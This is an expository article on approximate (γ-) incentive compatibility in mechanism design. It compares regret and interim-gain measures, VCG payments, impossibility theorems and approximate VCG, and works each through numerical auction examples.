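# Approximate (γ-) incentive compatibility in mechanism design

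## Truthful reporting and why designers give some of it up

A rule that turns people's private information into a joint decision is approximately incentive compatible, or γ-incentive compatible, if no participant can gain more than a small amount γ by misreporting. The idea belongs to mechanism design, the part of economics and computer science that studies how to write rules for auctions, elections and markets when participants have their own interests. Leonid Hurwicz posed the design problem and introduced the term "incentive compatibility" in papers from 1972 and 1973, as Novikov (2026) recounts in the survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*.

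A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports into an outcome and, where the setting allows money, payments. Each participant has a type, which is private information, usually how much they value each possible outcome. Participants report their types, possibly falsely. The mechanism's allocation rule determines the outcome, such as who gets which item, and its payment rule determines what everyone pays. Most of the theory assumes quasi-linear utility, in which a participant who values the outcome at $v$ and pays $p$ has utility $v - p$.

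The standard example is the second-price auction. Bidders submit sealed bids for one item, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In an example from *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2004), the top bid is 10 and the next is 8, so the winner pays 8. Suppose the item is worth 10 to her, so she gains 2. If she had bid 15 or 8.50, she would have won at the same price. If she had bid 7, she would have lost the item and the gain of 2. If the rival had bid 12 instead, her honest bid of 10 would have lost, and she could have won only by bidding above 12 and paying 12 for something worth 10. Her bid determines whether she wins but doesn't affect the price, so she does best by bidding her true value, which wins exactly when the price is below that value. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, she would have wanted to bid just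 over 8 if she had known the rival's bid.

### Exact incentive compatibility

Write $f$ for the allocation rule, $p_i$ for participant $i$'s payment, and $v_{-i}$ for the reports of everyone else. If participant $i$ reports $r$, the outcome is $f(r, v_{-i})$ and she pays $p_i(r, v_{-i})$. Her utility, $u_i(r, v_{-i})$, is what that outcome is worth to her under her true valuation $v_i$, minus the payment. By the definition that Lubin and Parkes (2012) give in *Approximate Strategyproofness*, a mechanism is exactly incentive compatible in dominant strategies if

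$$u_i(v_i', v_{-i}) \;\le\; u_i(v_i, v_{-i})$$

for every participant, every true valuation $v_i$, every misreport $v_i'$ and every set of reports by the others. "Truthful" and "strategyproof" are names for the same property. The weaker Bayesian form requires the inequality only on average, with the others' types following a known probability distribution and the others reporting honestly. A participant in a Bayesian mechanism may therefore wish, once the other reports are out, that she had lied. The guarantee also depends on the designer having the right distribution, and Lubin and Parkes think this makes Bayesian mechanisms too fragile to guide practical design.

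A designer can consider only truthful mechanisms without losing any equilibrium outcomes, a result known as the revelation principle. Take a bargaining game in which a buyer and a seller each name a price and, if the buyer's is higher, trade at the average of the two. Neither has reason to name their true value. If both values are uniform between 0 and 1, in one equilibrium a seller with value $v_s$ asks for $\tfrac{2}{3}v_s + \tfrac{1}{4}$ and a buyer with value $v_b$ offers $\tfrac{2}{3}v_b + \tfrac{1}{12}$. Now add a broker who asks both for their true values, computes these two prices for them, and applies the original rule. Honesty is now an equilibrium, and the outcome is the same. Anyone with an incentive to lie to the broker would have had an incentive "to lie to himself in the original game", as Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) put it in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*.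 Novikov points out that the principle does not rule out other, dishonest equilibria in the new mechanism.

The case for approximate incentive compatibility has to rest on the assumption that people report honestly when the gain from lying is too small, or too hard to find, to be worth the effort. Lubin and Parkes motivate the relaxation this way, with participants who know little about the other reports or who find strategic behaviour burdensome. Without this assumption, the relaxation would seem pointless, because the revelation principle shows that for any equilibrium of a manipulable mechanism, some truthful mechanism produces the same outcome.

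### Payments that make honesty optimal

When the aim is to maximise surplus, the total value of the outcome to all participants, a general recipe exists. It carries the names of William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, hence VCG. The auctioneer picks the allocation $x^*$ with the highest total reported value and charges participant $i$

$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(x) \;-\; \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(x^*),$$

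where $\hat v_j$ is the valuation that $j$ reports. The first term is what the others could have had between them if $i$ had stayed at home, and the second is what they get now, so $i$ pays for the loss that her presence imposes on them. Her utility is then

$$v_i(x^*) + \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(x^*) \;-\; \max_x \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(x).$$

She can't influence the last term. The other two add up to total surplus, with her true value in it, so she wants the allocation that maximizes this sum, and an honest report gets the auctioneer to choose it. The argument requires an exact maximum, so it can't be relied on when the auctioneer's algorithm only comes close to the best allocation.

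An example from Ausubel and Milgrom illustrates the formula. Two bidders compete for two identical items. Bidder 1 offers 12 for one and 13 for both, while bidder 2 offers 12 for one and 20 for both. The best allocation gives each bidder one item, for a total value of 24. Without bidder 1, bidder 2 would have received a value of 20 instead of 12, so bidder 1 pays 20 − 12 = 8. By the same reasoning, bidder 2 pays 13 − 12 = 1. Bidder 1 therefore pays eight times as much as bidder 2 for an identical item, although both offered 12 for it. A designer who dislikes this difference cannot remove it within the exact theory because, under mild conditions on the possible valuations, VCG is the only mechanism in which honesty is always a dominant strategy, the outcome is always efficient, and losers neither pay nor receive anything.

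There is more room where a type is a single number, such as the value of winning. Here Roger Myerson's lemma of 1981 applies, which lecture slides from Charles University state in full: payments exist that make an allocation rule truthful if and only if the rule is monotone, meaning that a higher bid never gets a bidder less. The payments are then unique, once a bid of zero costs nothing:

$$p_i(b_i, b_{-i}) = \int_0^{b_i} z \, \frac{d}{dz} x_i(z, b_{-i}) \, dz,$$

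with $x_i$ for the amount that bidder $i$ receives and $b$ for the bids. If she either wins or loses, this comes down to a threshold payment. Losers pay nothing, and the winner pays the lowest bid with which she would still have won, the "critical value" in a lecture at the University of Edinburgh (2026). In the auction above it is 8.

In the win-or-lose case, a truthful rule must be monotone and charge winners the threshold bid. The price of winning, $p$, cannot depend on the winner's own bid, or she would switch to the winning bid with the lowest price. Suppose the rule is not monotone, and a bid of 5 wins while a bid of 7 loses. An honest bidder with value 5 must not regret winning, so $p$ is at most 5, and a bidder with value 7 gains at least 2 by bidding 5. Now suppose the rule is monotone. If $p$ is below the threshold, bidders with values between the two lose when honest and would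 profit from overbidding. If $p$ is above the threshold, honest bidders with values between the two win but pay more than their value, so they would rather lose.

The lemma does not require an optimal allocation, so with single-number types a designer can use a quick, crude allocation rule as long as it is monotone. Richer types remove most of this freedom. Kevin Roberts proved, in a theorem Novikov cites, that if there are at least three outcomes, each can occur, and valuations are unrestricted, then payments can make an allocation rule truthful only if it is in effect a weighted VCG rule, which maximises a weighted sum of values plus a fixed bonus for each outcome.

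### What exactness rules out

When a mechanism is exactly truthful, participants need not guess what others will do, officials can give everyone the same advice, and analysts can treat the reports as real preferences. Lubin and Parkes add that school officials have cited fairness to unsophisticated families as a reason for adopting a less manipulable assignment system. But requiring exact truthfulness conflicts with other things designers want.

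Gibbard (1973) proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite proved soon after, that a strategyproof voting rule that can elect any of three or more candidates must let one voter dictate the result. The theorem applies to rules that involve no chance and accept every ranking of the candidates.

Even Bayesian incentive compatibility can rule out efficient trade between one buyer and one seller. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, if the ranges of possible values overlap and every value in them has positive density, no incentive-compatible mechanism that both sides willingly join can bring about every worthwhile trade without outside money. With both values uniform between 0 and 1, the smallest sufficient subsidy is 1/6, which equals the entire expected gain from trade. Without a subsidy, the best attainable rule allows trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's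 by at least 1/4. This rule keeps 27/32 of the possible gains, and the split-the-difference game already achieves it. The impossibility result is also sensitive to small changes in the distribution of values. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, each with probability one half, a fixed price of 2 meets every requirement. But if even a tiny probability is spread over the whole of both ranges, no mechanism can meet them all.

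When several items are for sale, VCG can produce an outcome outside the core, the set of outcomes that no group of participants, seller included, could improve on by dealing among themselves. Suppose two spectrum licences are for sale. Bidder 1 will pay 2 billion dollars for the pair and nothing for one alone, while bidders 2 and 3 will each pay 2 billion for a single licence. VCG gives bidders 2 and 3 a licence each and charges them nothing, because neither one's presence makes the other bidders worse off. The seller and bidder 1 could both do better by trading with each other, so this outcome is outside the core. Goeree and Lien (2016), in *On the impossibility of core-selecting auctions*, proved that any auction whose equilibrium outcomes always lie in the core gives everyone the same payoffs as VCG. So where the VCG outcome can fall outside the core, no such auction exists, even if the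 designer requires only Bayesian equilibrium.

Finally, truthful reporting can conflict with fast computation. When bidders have values for bundles, finding the allocation with the highest surplus is generally intractable. Fast algorithms that ignore incentives secure a constant fraction of that surplus for broad classes of valuations without complementarities, but Rubinstein and Singla (2026) note in *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* that these algorithms are not generally truthful. Their own truthful mechanism posts randomised prices and comes within a factor of order $\log\log m$ of the optimum for $m$ items, improving on the previous best of $(\log\log m)^2$. The new factor grows so slowly that the remaining gap may matter little in practice.

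The gap is much wider under tighter restrictions. Dobzinski (2010), in *An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations*, showed that if the auctioneer may only ask what a given bundle is worth, a truthful mechanism needs exponentially many questions to do appreciably better than a factor of $\sqrt m$. This bound does not apply to posted prices, because buyers pick their favourite bundle, which is more informative than the value of a single bundle. Dobzinski and Vondrák (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of Truthfulness in Combinatorial Auctions*, found that the difficulty persists when valuations have short descriptions and truth-telling only has to be optimal on average over the mechanism's coin tosses.

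The most striking case, from Qiu's *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (2026), concerns "gross substitutes" valuations, under which a rise in the price of some items never makes a buyer drop another. For these valuations, bidders can find the exact optimum with modest communication, and VCG makes honesty optimal as long as the others also follow their prescribed strategies. Qiu requires honesty to be optimal whatever the others do, even if they react perversely to earlier messages. Under this requirement, any deterministic mechanism with modest communication, voluntary participation and no payments to bidders falls short of the optimum by a factor that grows at least roughly as the seventh root of $m$.

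### Manipulable rules in use

In most real-world auctions, bidders can gain by misreporting their values. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, list first-price auctions as the usual format, including in nearly all procurement where suppliers bid on bundles. The US Treasury began selling bills in 1929 by discriminatory auction, in which winners pay what they bid, and later adopted uniform-price auctions, in which all winners pay the same market-clearing price. Search engines sell advertising slots by generalised second-price auction, in which higher bidders get higher slots and each pays the next bid down for each click. Although winners don't pay their own bids, an advertiser can still gain by bidding less than a click is worth to her. Suppose two slots draw 100 and 90 clicks, a click is worth 10 to her, and her rivals bid 9 and 1. An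 honest bid of 10 wins the top slot for a gain of 100 × (10 − 9) = 100, while a bid of 5 wins the second slot for a gain of 90 × (10 − 1) = 810.

Designers use such rules partly for convenience. The rules are easier to explain, and several display advertising exchanges moved to first-price auctions around 2018 because ad buyers believed them more transparent. VCG generally requires a bid on every bundle, and 20 items make more than a million bundles. Working out the value of just one can be a hard planning problem. Bidders may also be reluctant to reveal their true values to a buyer who will use them to set the terms of next year's auction. For a private seller, the zero revenue in the licence example is probably reason enough to avoid VCG, and Ausubel and Milgrom call the revenue problem decisive for most practical applications.

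Designers also give up exact truthfulness because VCG itself easily loses it when its assumptions fail. One assumption is quasi-linear utility, which rules out budget limits. Ausubel and Milgrom describe a bidder who values each of two licences at 1 billion dollars but cannot bid more than 1.2 billion in total. One rival bids 800 million for a single licence, and another bids either 1.1 billion or nothing. If the second rival bids nothing, the bidder should offer less than 400 million for a single licence, to win both. If the second rival bids 1.1 billion, she should offer more than 800 million, to win one. She therefore has no dominant strategy, even though the price she would pay is within her budget in both cases. Bidders can also gain by using false names. If one company that values the licences at half a billion each replaces bidders 2 and 3 in the earlier licence sale, it should lose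 to bidder 1. But if it enters under two names and bids 2 billion under each, it wins both licences and pays nothing.

Designers therefore often have to choose between a rule that can be manipulated only in theory and one that can be manipulated in practice, and the exact definition of strategyproofness does not distinguish between them. Lubin and Parkes observe that a mechanism fails to be strategyproof even if only one participant can gain a little from a lie on a single occasion. A first-price auction, where nearly every bidder has reason to shade every bid, fails in the same sense.

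## Defining the tolerated gain

Approximate incentive compatibility takes the inequality for exact incentive compatibility and lets it fail by at most γ. A mechanism is γ-incentive compatible if

$$u_i(v_i', v_{-i}) \;\le\; u_i(v_i, v_{-i}) + \gamma$$

for every participant $i$, every true valuation $v_i$, every misreport $v_i'$ and every set of reports $v_{-i}$ by the others. Setting γ = 0 gives back the exact definition. If all utilities lie between −1 and 1, every mechanism is 2-incentive compatible, so the label is empty without a number, and the number of interest is the smallest γ for which the inequality holds. Many papers write ε for it.

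Most papers relax this definition by replacing at least one "every" with an average or a probability. Lubin and Parkes sort the resulting measures by what a participant knows about the others' reports when she chooses her lie, and by whether the designer guards against the worst case or relies on a probability distribution over participants' types. These choices can change γ by a factor of twelve even in a simple auction.

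### One auction, five values of γ

Two bidders want one item, and their values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The higher bid wins, and the winner pays her own bid. One bidder has value $v$, and her rival has value $w$ and bids it honestly. If she is honest too, her utility is zero, since she either loses or pays what the item is worth to her. Her gain from lying is therefore the utility she gets when she lies.

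Suppose first that she knows $w$. If $w$ is below $v$, she should bid a hair above $w$, which wins the item for a gain of almost $v - w$. If $w$ is above $v$, no bid helps her. Her ex post regret is what she could have gained by the best misreport, given everyone else's report:

$$\text{regret}_i(v_i, v_{-i}) = \sup_{v_i'} \big[\, u_i(v_i', v_{-i}) - u_i(v_i, v_{-i}) \,\big],$$

where $u_i$ is her utility, judged by her true valuation, from the reports in brackets. In this auction it equals $v - w$ or zero, whichever is larger. It peaks at $v = 1$ and $w = 0$, so under the definition above γ is 1, the entire value of the item.

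A designer who trusts the uniform distribution may find this too gloomy, since a rival with a value near 0 seldom turns up. The average regret of a bidder with value $v$ is

$$\int_0^v (v - w)\, dw = \frac{v^2}{2},$$

which is 1/2 for the highest type. Averaging over her own value as well gives 1/6.

In both averages, the bidder sees $w$ before she lies. If she knows only the distribution, she has to choose a single bid $b$ against every possible $w$. She wins with probability $b$ and then gains $v - b$, so her expected gain is $b(v - b)$. The best bid is $b = v/2$, which gives her an interim gain of $v^2/4$. This is 1/4 for the highest type and 1/12 on average over types.

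| How the designer treats types | Bidder knows the rival's bid (ex post) | Bidder knows only the distribution (interim) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case over both values | 1 | undefined |
| Highest own value, average over the rival's | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Average over both values | 1/6 | 1/12 |

### What the participant knows

Ex post regret assumes that participants have more information than bidders in a sealed-bid auction usually have. Lubin and Parkes still see reasons to use it. It is simple and closely related to exact strategyproofness. If worst-case regret is zero, the mechanism is strategyproof, and if average regret is zero, it is strategyproof except on type profiles that occur with probability zero. Participants may also learn the other reports afterwards, and those who discover that they could have gained by lying may think the mechanism unfair.

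Interim gain matches what bidders know more closely than ex post regret does, though it is probably harder to analyse and compute. It is also a weaker guarantee, because a mechanism with zero interim gain is only Bayesian incentive compatible and can still have large ex post regret. Suppose two participants each independently draw a private whole number from 1 to 10, uniformly at random, and the mechanism pays participant 1 a prize of 1 if the two reported numbers match. Every report wins with probability 1/10, so she gains nothing in expectation by lying. But with probability 9/10 the two numbers differ and the right lie would have won her the prize, so her expected ex post regret is 0.9.

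Interim gain also assumes the others are honest. If the rival in the first-price auction bids $w/2$ instead of $w$, a bid of $b$, up to 1/2, wins with probability $2b$. The best bid is still $v/2$, but the expected gain over honesty doubles from $v^2/4$ to $v^2/2$. A small interim γ therefore makes honesty an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody gains much by being the only liar, but it doesn't make honesty an approximately dominant strategy.

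Worst-case regret usually covers dishonest rivals too. Balcan and colleagues distinguish ex post incentive compatibility, where the others report truthfully, from the dominant-strategy version, where they may report anything. When a participant's utility depends only on her own type and the reports, a rival's lie affects her in the same way as an honest report from a rival of a different type. A bound that holds for all honest profiles therefore also holds for dishonest ones.

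Both kinds of measure are in current use. *EGA-V1* (2025), a paper on online advertising, uses ex post regret averaged over sampled valuations. Its constraint is zero regret for every advertiser, which it meets only approximately. *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers* (2026) uses an interim measure and requires one bound on the expected gain of every player on the demand side of an electricity market. An average over participants could hide the gain available to prosumers, who also produce electricity, because under the standard mechanism ordinary consumers' gain from misreporting shrinks as the market grows, while prosumers' gain does not.

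### What the designer assumes

The values 1/2 and 1/4 for the highest type depend on the uniform distribution, and may be far too low if the designer has the wrong distribution. Lubin and Parkes include an intermediate approach, in which the designer assumes that the others' types are drawn independently from the same distribution but takes the worst case over all possible distributions. In the first-price auction this brings γ back to 1. If the rival's value is almost always close to zero, a bidder with value 1 can bid slightly more than that and keep nearly the whole value of the item. She doesn't need to see the rival's bid to do this, so the interim measure is 1 too.

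This approach is more useful in auctions where a bidder gains by lying only when the other reports form a precise combination. If those reports are drawn independently from one distribution, that combination may be rare, in which case it adds little to the expected gain.

An average can also hide rare but very profitable lies. Schummer (1999) avoided averages in *Almost-dominant Strategy Implementation*, and a 2002 revision explains why. A rule can satisfy a Bayesian definition even if it offers a small chance of a very large gain from lying. This is reasonable only if the players share the planner's beliefs and have no further information, such as a rival's bid.

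### Probabilities, percentiles and small lies

Some measures depend only on how often a profitable lie exists, regardless of the size of the gain. In the first-price auction, a given bidder has a profitable lie when her value is the higher of the two, which happens with probability 1/2. The probability that at least one bidder has one is 1, because the winner could have won for less. For a randomized mechanism, the designer can instead fix the reports, compute the probability over the mechanism's random choices that a participant has a profitable lie, and take the worst case over reports.

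Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez used a related test to compare mechanisms, including school admission rules. Under their test, one mechanism is at least as manipulable as another if it can be manipulated at every type profile where the other can. Balcan and colleagues object that this test leaves many pairs of mechanisms unranked. Lubin and Parkes think yes-or-no measures are useful for explaining designs already in use but probably too crude for choosing what to build.

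Percentiles reflect both the size of the regret and how often it occurs. In the example, regret exceeds $t$ with probability $(1 - t)^2/2$, so the median is zero, the 75th percentile is about 0.29, and the 95th is about 0.68. Lubin and Parkes suggest percentiles as a compromise between ex post and interim measures. Participants who don't know the other reports can't obtain the full gain measured by ex post regret, and using a percentile such as the 75th is a simple way to allow for this. Lubin and Parkes report some experimental support but, as of 2012, no theory connecting the two kinds of measure.

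No general inequality connects the 75th percentile of regret to the interim gain, because either can be large while the other is small. In the number-matching game, the percentile is 1 and the interim gain is 0. Conversely, if one lie gains 10 with probability 1/10 and otherwise changes nothing, and no other lie helps, the percentile is 0 and the interim gain is 1. A percentile might still be a good proxy for the interim gain in a particular family of auctions, but a designer would have to check this.

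Marginal measures consider only small lies. Let $\text{regret}_i(h, v)$ be the most that participant $i$ can gain at the type profile $v$ by a misreport within distance $h$ of the truth. Her marginal incentive is

$$\lim_{h \to 0} \frac{\text{regret}_i(h, v)}{h}.$$

The marginal incentive is 1 for the winner of a first-price auction, since each cent she takes off her bid saves her a cent until she reaches the rival's bid. In a generalised second-price auction, it is zero except where a tiny change in the bid would move the bidder to another slot, because her payment doesn't depend on her own bid while she stays in the same slot. The advertiser in the earlier example had a marginal incentive of zero at her honest bid of 10, but her regret was 710 because she could have gained that much by bidding 5.

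Marginal incentives can't replace regret as a measure, but they matter if bidders adjust their bids in small steps, as they might in a repeated auction that gives them feedback. Lubin and Parkes recommend treating them as at least a secondary consideration.

### Which measures bound which

Write $R$ for measures based on ex post regret and $G$ for interim gains, both for the participant's most favourable type. The subscripts stand for the overall worst case, the worst case over independent and identical distributions ("iid"), and a fixed prior distribution. Lubin and Parkes give these inequalities:

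$$R_{\text{worst}} \ge R_{\text{iid}} \ge R_{\text{prior}}, \qquad G_{\text{iid}} \ge G_{\text{prior}}, \qquad R_{\text{iid}} \ge G_{\text{iid}}, \qquad R_{\text{prior}} \ge G_{\text{prior}}.$$

The comparisons between "iid" and "prior" require the others' types to be independent and identically distributed under the prior, given the participant's own type. Even without this condition, $R_{\text{worst}}$ is at least $R_{\text{prior}}$, because an average never exceeds a maximum. Regret is at least as large as interim gain because the participant can choose a different lie for each set of reports under regret, but must use a single lie for all of them under interim gain. In the first-price auction, the regret measures are 1, 1 and 1/2, and the interim measures are 1 and 1/4.

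A bound on worst-case regret therefore bounds all the other measures in this list. Bounds on the others imply much less. If the average regret is $r$, then by Markov's inequality regret reaches $t$ with probability at most $r/t$. In the example, the average regret is 1/6, so regret reaches 1/2 with probability at most 1/3, though the actual probability is 1/8. If a useful lie exists with probability at most δ and never gains more than $H$, the average regret is at most $\delta H$.

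Other pairs have no fixed order. In the first-price auction, the interim gain of the most favourable type is 1/4, which exceeds the regret averaged over all types, 1/6. The order reverses in the matching game, where the interim gain is 0 and participant 1's average regret is 0.9. Neither a small probability of gaining nor a small gain implies the other, since a lie may gain a cent every time or a fortune once in a million auctions.

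### Units

A tolerance of 0.01 means little without the scale on which utility is measured. Balcan and colleagues scale utilities to lie between −1 and 1. Rescaling them to lie between −H and H multiplies γ by H without changing the incentives. In the first-price auction, the highest type's interim gain of 1/4 becomes 250,000 dollars if values range up to a million dollars.

It helps to compare the gain with the bidder's own value or with total surplus. The interim gain $v^2/4$ is 25% of the item's value to a bidder with $v = 1$, but only 2.5% to one with $v = 0.1$. The higher of the two values averages 2/3, so the average interim gain of 1/12 is one eighth of the surplus the auction can be expected to create.

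These two comparisons can lead to very different judgements when there are many participants. Kothari, Parkes and Suri (2004), in *Approximately-Strategyproof and Tractable Multi-Unit Auctions*, study an auction whose allocation algorithm comes within a factor $1 + \varepsilon$ of the best surplus. They call it $\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$-strategyproof, but the gain they bound is this fraction multiplied by the total surplus $V$:

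$$\gamma = \frac{\varepsilon}{1 + \varepsilon}\, V.$$

With an algorithmic error of 1% and a surplus of 10 million dollars, γ is about 99,000 dollars. A bidder who expects to make 5 million dollars may well ignore a gain of that size. But if a thousand similar bidders share the surplus, each makes 10,000 dollars on average. The bound is about ten times that, so it gives these bidders almost no guarantee.

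Without money, there may be no common unit for measuring the gain from a lie. A voter's ranking of candidates, for example, does not show how much she prefers one to another. Lubin and Parkes allow any utility function between 0 and 1 that agrees with the ranking, but the worst-case measure then gives γ = 1 for every rule that is not strategyproof. This is because whenever a lie gets a voter a candidate she prefers, some admissible utility function gives that candidate a utility near 1 and the one she would otherwise get a utility near 0. Averages over the other voters' rankings avoid this problem.

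Schummer measured gains in a divisible, tradable good, such as money, rather than in units of utility. A lie is worthwhile for a participant only if she would prefer its outcome to the honest outcome plus γ units of this good. If nobody ever has a worthwhile lie, honesty is "almost dominant". For quasi-linear utilities, this condition is the inequality at the start of this section. Schummer's paper is an early source of the additive version.

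Schummer applied the idea to two people with linear preferences who divide a stock of money and a stock of one other good, say apples. Under exact strategyproofness, an efficient rule must always give everything to the same person. If honesty only has to be almost dominant, with a tolerated gain γ of less than a fifth of the money, one person must still receive all but at most 2γ of the money, but the apples can go to either person.

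In one such rule, person 1 starts with everything. If person 2 cares more about money relative to apples than she does, she gives him 2γ in money. If he cares less about money, she gives him as many apples as are worth γ to her. For example, if γ is one dollar and there are 100 apples, which she values at a cent each and he values more highly, he gets all 100. However small γ is, he gets all the apples under some preferences, so the set of possible outcomes jumps as soon as γ is above zero. But the rule remains very unequal, because what person 1 gives up is never worth more than 2γ to her.

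### Five tolerances under one name

Balcan and colleagues describe γ-incentive compatibility as a cap on the utility that anyone can gain by misreporting, citing papers by Kothari, Archer, Dekel, Dütting and their co-authors. These four groups do not all define the tolerated gain in the same way, and the interim gain that Balcan and colleagues estimate differs from all of their definitions.

The description fits Kothari and colleagues best. Their bound holds for any bids by the others, so it limits ex post regret in the worst case. But the bound varies with the bids because total surplus does, so getting a single γ requires using the largest surplus that could arise.

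The idea of a tolerated gain fits *An Approximate Truthful Mechanism for Combinatorial Auctions with Single Parameter Agents* (Archer, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2004) least well. The paper studies a randomised auction and calls it truthful with error probability δ if, for any true value and any bids by the others, honesty is suboptimal with probability at most δ over the auction's coin tosses. This definition does not depend on the size of the gain. The paper calls a small gain, for which it cites Schummer, and a small probability of gain "orthogonal" notions, and it chooses the latter.

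The auction is also exactly truthful in expectation over the coin tosses, so a risk-neutral bidder who must bid before the tosses gains nothing by lying, and her γ is zero. The small error probability is useful for bidders who are not risk-neutral. To exploit an error, they would need to know the other bids, and a lie that helps them under one set of coin tosses may hurt them under others.

Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010), in *Incentive compatible regression learning*, limit the size of the gain, but only with high probability. In their setting, a mechanism fits a function to randomly sampled points that the participants label. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, nobody can gain more than γ, whatever the others report. The theorem gives no bound for the remaining samples. This single probability statement covers all possible reports at once, whereas Archer and colleagues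 make a separate statement for each set of bids.

Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, train neural networks to act as auctions and measure the expected ex post regret,

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{v_i'} u_i(v_i', v_{-i}) - u_i(v_i, v_{-i})\Big],$$

with the average taken over everyone's types, including the bidder's own. They note that an auction is strategyproof if and only if this is zero for every bidder, provided that the distribution covers all possible type profiles. But the equivalence holds only at zero. An average regret of 0.001 could mean a regret of 0.001 everywhere, or a regret of 1 in one profile out of a thousand.

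Balcan and colleagues themselves separate this measure from their own and call the two sets of bounds complementary. They average over the others' types before choosing the best lie, and then take the worst case over the participant's own type:

$$\gamma = \max_{i,\, v_i,\, v_i'} \; \mathbb{E}_{v_{-i}}\big[\, u_i(v_i', v_{-i}) - u_i(v_i, v_{-i}) \,\big].$$

The last column of the table shows each notion applied to the two-bidder first-price auction. That auction uses no coin tosses or sampled points, so the probability that Archer and colleagues limit is 1 in the worst case, and Dekel and colleagues' bound reduces to worst-case regret.

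| Group | What has to be small | Source of the average or probability | First-price example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kothari and colleagues | Gain, for any reports | None | 1 |
| Archer and colleagues | Probability that some lie pays, for any reports | Mechanism's coin tosses | 1 (a probability) |
| Dekel and colleagues | Gain, for any reports, unless the sample is bad | Sampled data points | 1 |
| Dütting and colleagues | Average ex post regret | Everyone's types | 1/6 |
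| Balcan and colleagues | Expected gain from one lie, for any own type | The others' types | 1/4 |

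## Payments when the best allocation is too hard to compute

When finding the best allocation takes too long, the auctioneer can run a fast algorithm that comes close and apply the VCG formula to whatever allocation $\hat x$ it returns. Participant $i$'s utility is then

$$v_i(\hat x) + \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(\hat x) - h_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the total reported value that the algorithm finds for the others when $i$ is absent. As in exact VCG, she wants the allocation with the highest surplus, counted with her true value and the others' reports. But an approximate algorithm may miss that allocation when she is honest, and a false report may lead it there. Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, observe that this is the only reason to lie in such a mechanism: a bidder lies to help the algorithm find a better outcome.

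### The gain is at most the algorithm's error

A lie can therefore gain no more than the algorithm has lost. Let $V$ be the highest possible surplus, again counted with $i$'s true value and the others' reports, and suppose the algorithm always comes within a factor $1 + \varepsilon$ of the best total. If $i$ is honest, the first two terms of her utility add up to at least $V/(1+\varepsilon)$. Whatever she reports instead, they can't add up to more than $V$. Her gain is therefore at most

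$$V - \frac{V}{1+\varepsilon} = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\, V,$$

which is the bound that Kothari and colleagues proved. The argument works for any kind of auction. It doesn't matter how accurately the algorithm computes $h_i$, as long as $i$'s report plays no part in it. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses the same reasoning where the error comes from costs that the mechanism has to learn.

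For an example with ε = 0.1, suppose two bidders have these values for two options:

| Option | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| B | 60 | 49 | 109 |

The algorithm may return any option with a total of at least 109/1.1, or about 99.1, so it may return A, whose total is 100. Suppose it does, and that it also picks A when bidder 1 is absent, so $h_1$ is 50. If bidder 1 is honest, she pays 50 − 50 = 0 and her utility is 50. If she reports 70 for option B, B's reported total rises to 119. The algorithm must now return an option with a total of at least 119/1.1, or about 108.2, which rules out A, so it returns B. She pays 50 − 49 = 1 for an option worth 60 to her, so her utility is 59. She gains 9 by lying, just under the bound of 9.9.

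An approximate algorithm can also leave an honest bidder worse off than if she had not taken part. Suppose the other bidders together value option X at 110 and option Y at 100, while she values Y at 5 and X at 0. With ε = 0.1, the algorithm may return Y, for a total of 105, when she bids, and X when she does not. She then pays 110 − 100 = 10 for something worth 5 to her.

Capping each payment at the bidder's own bid can break the bound, because the cap lets a bidder lower her own price. Kothari and colleagues suggested an adjustment that amounts to this cap in a 2002 draft, and wrote that it would not affect the bound. Suppose the bidder values Y at 21. The best total is now 121, so the bound is 11. If she is honest, the algorithm may return X, and she gets nothing. If she reports a value of 1 for Y, it may return Y, and the cap reduces her payment from 10 to 1, so she gains 20. The auctioneer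 can protect honest bidders more safely by using the allocations she already computed to find the payments, each with one bidder left out. She compares these with the original allocation and carries out whichever has the highest total reported value. The result is still within a factor $1 + \varepsilon$ of the best, so the bound holds. Its total is also never below any $h_i$, so no honest bidder loses.

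### Small bidders, fines and efficiency

The bound can exceed everything that a small bidder has at stake. Each bidder's VCG payment depends on how well the others do, so an error anywhere in the allocation can affect her utility in full, however small she is. *Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement* (Shao, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound based on participants' size, for a market in which households trade electricity. It states that if no participant changes total welfare by more than $C$, and the algorithm secures at least a fraction α of the best total, then no one can gain more than $(1 - \alpha)C$ by lying. The example with options A and B contradicts this. Bidder 1 contributes at most 60, and α is 1/1.1, so her gain should be no more than about 5.5, but it is 9.

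Shao and colleagues also propose fining liars, which still works with the correct bound. If the operator detects a lie with probability ρ, a fine of γ/ρ cancels a gain of γ on average. With a detection probability of 0.6, a fine of 15 would offset bidder 1's gain of 9. To detect lies, however, the operator must be able to compare a bid with the bidder's true value. This may be feasible for a household with a metered solar panel, but an auctioneer usually cannot do it.

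The bound also does not limit how much lies can damage the outcome, as Kothari and colleagues acknowledge. A single profitable lie is harmless if everyone else is honest, and in the example it raises the surplus from 100 to 109. But if several bidders lie, each is correcting the algorithm based on false reports, and the surplus may fall.

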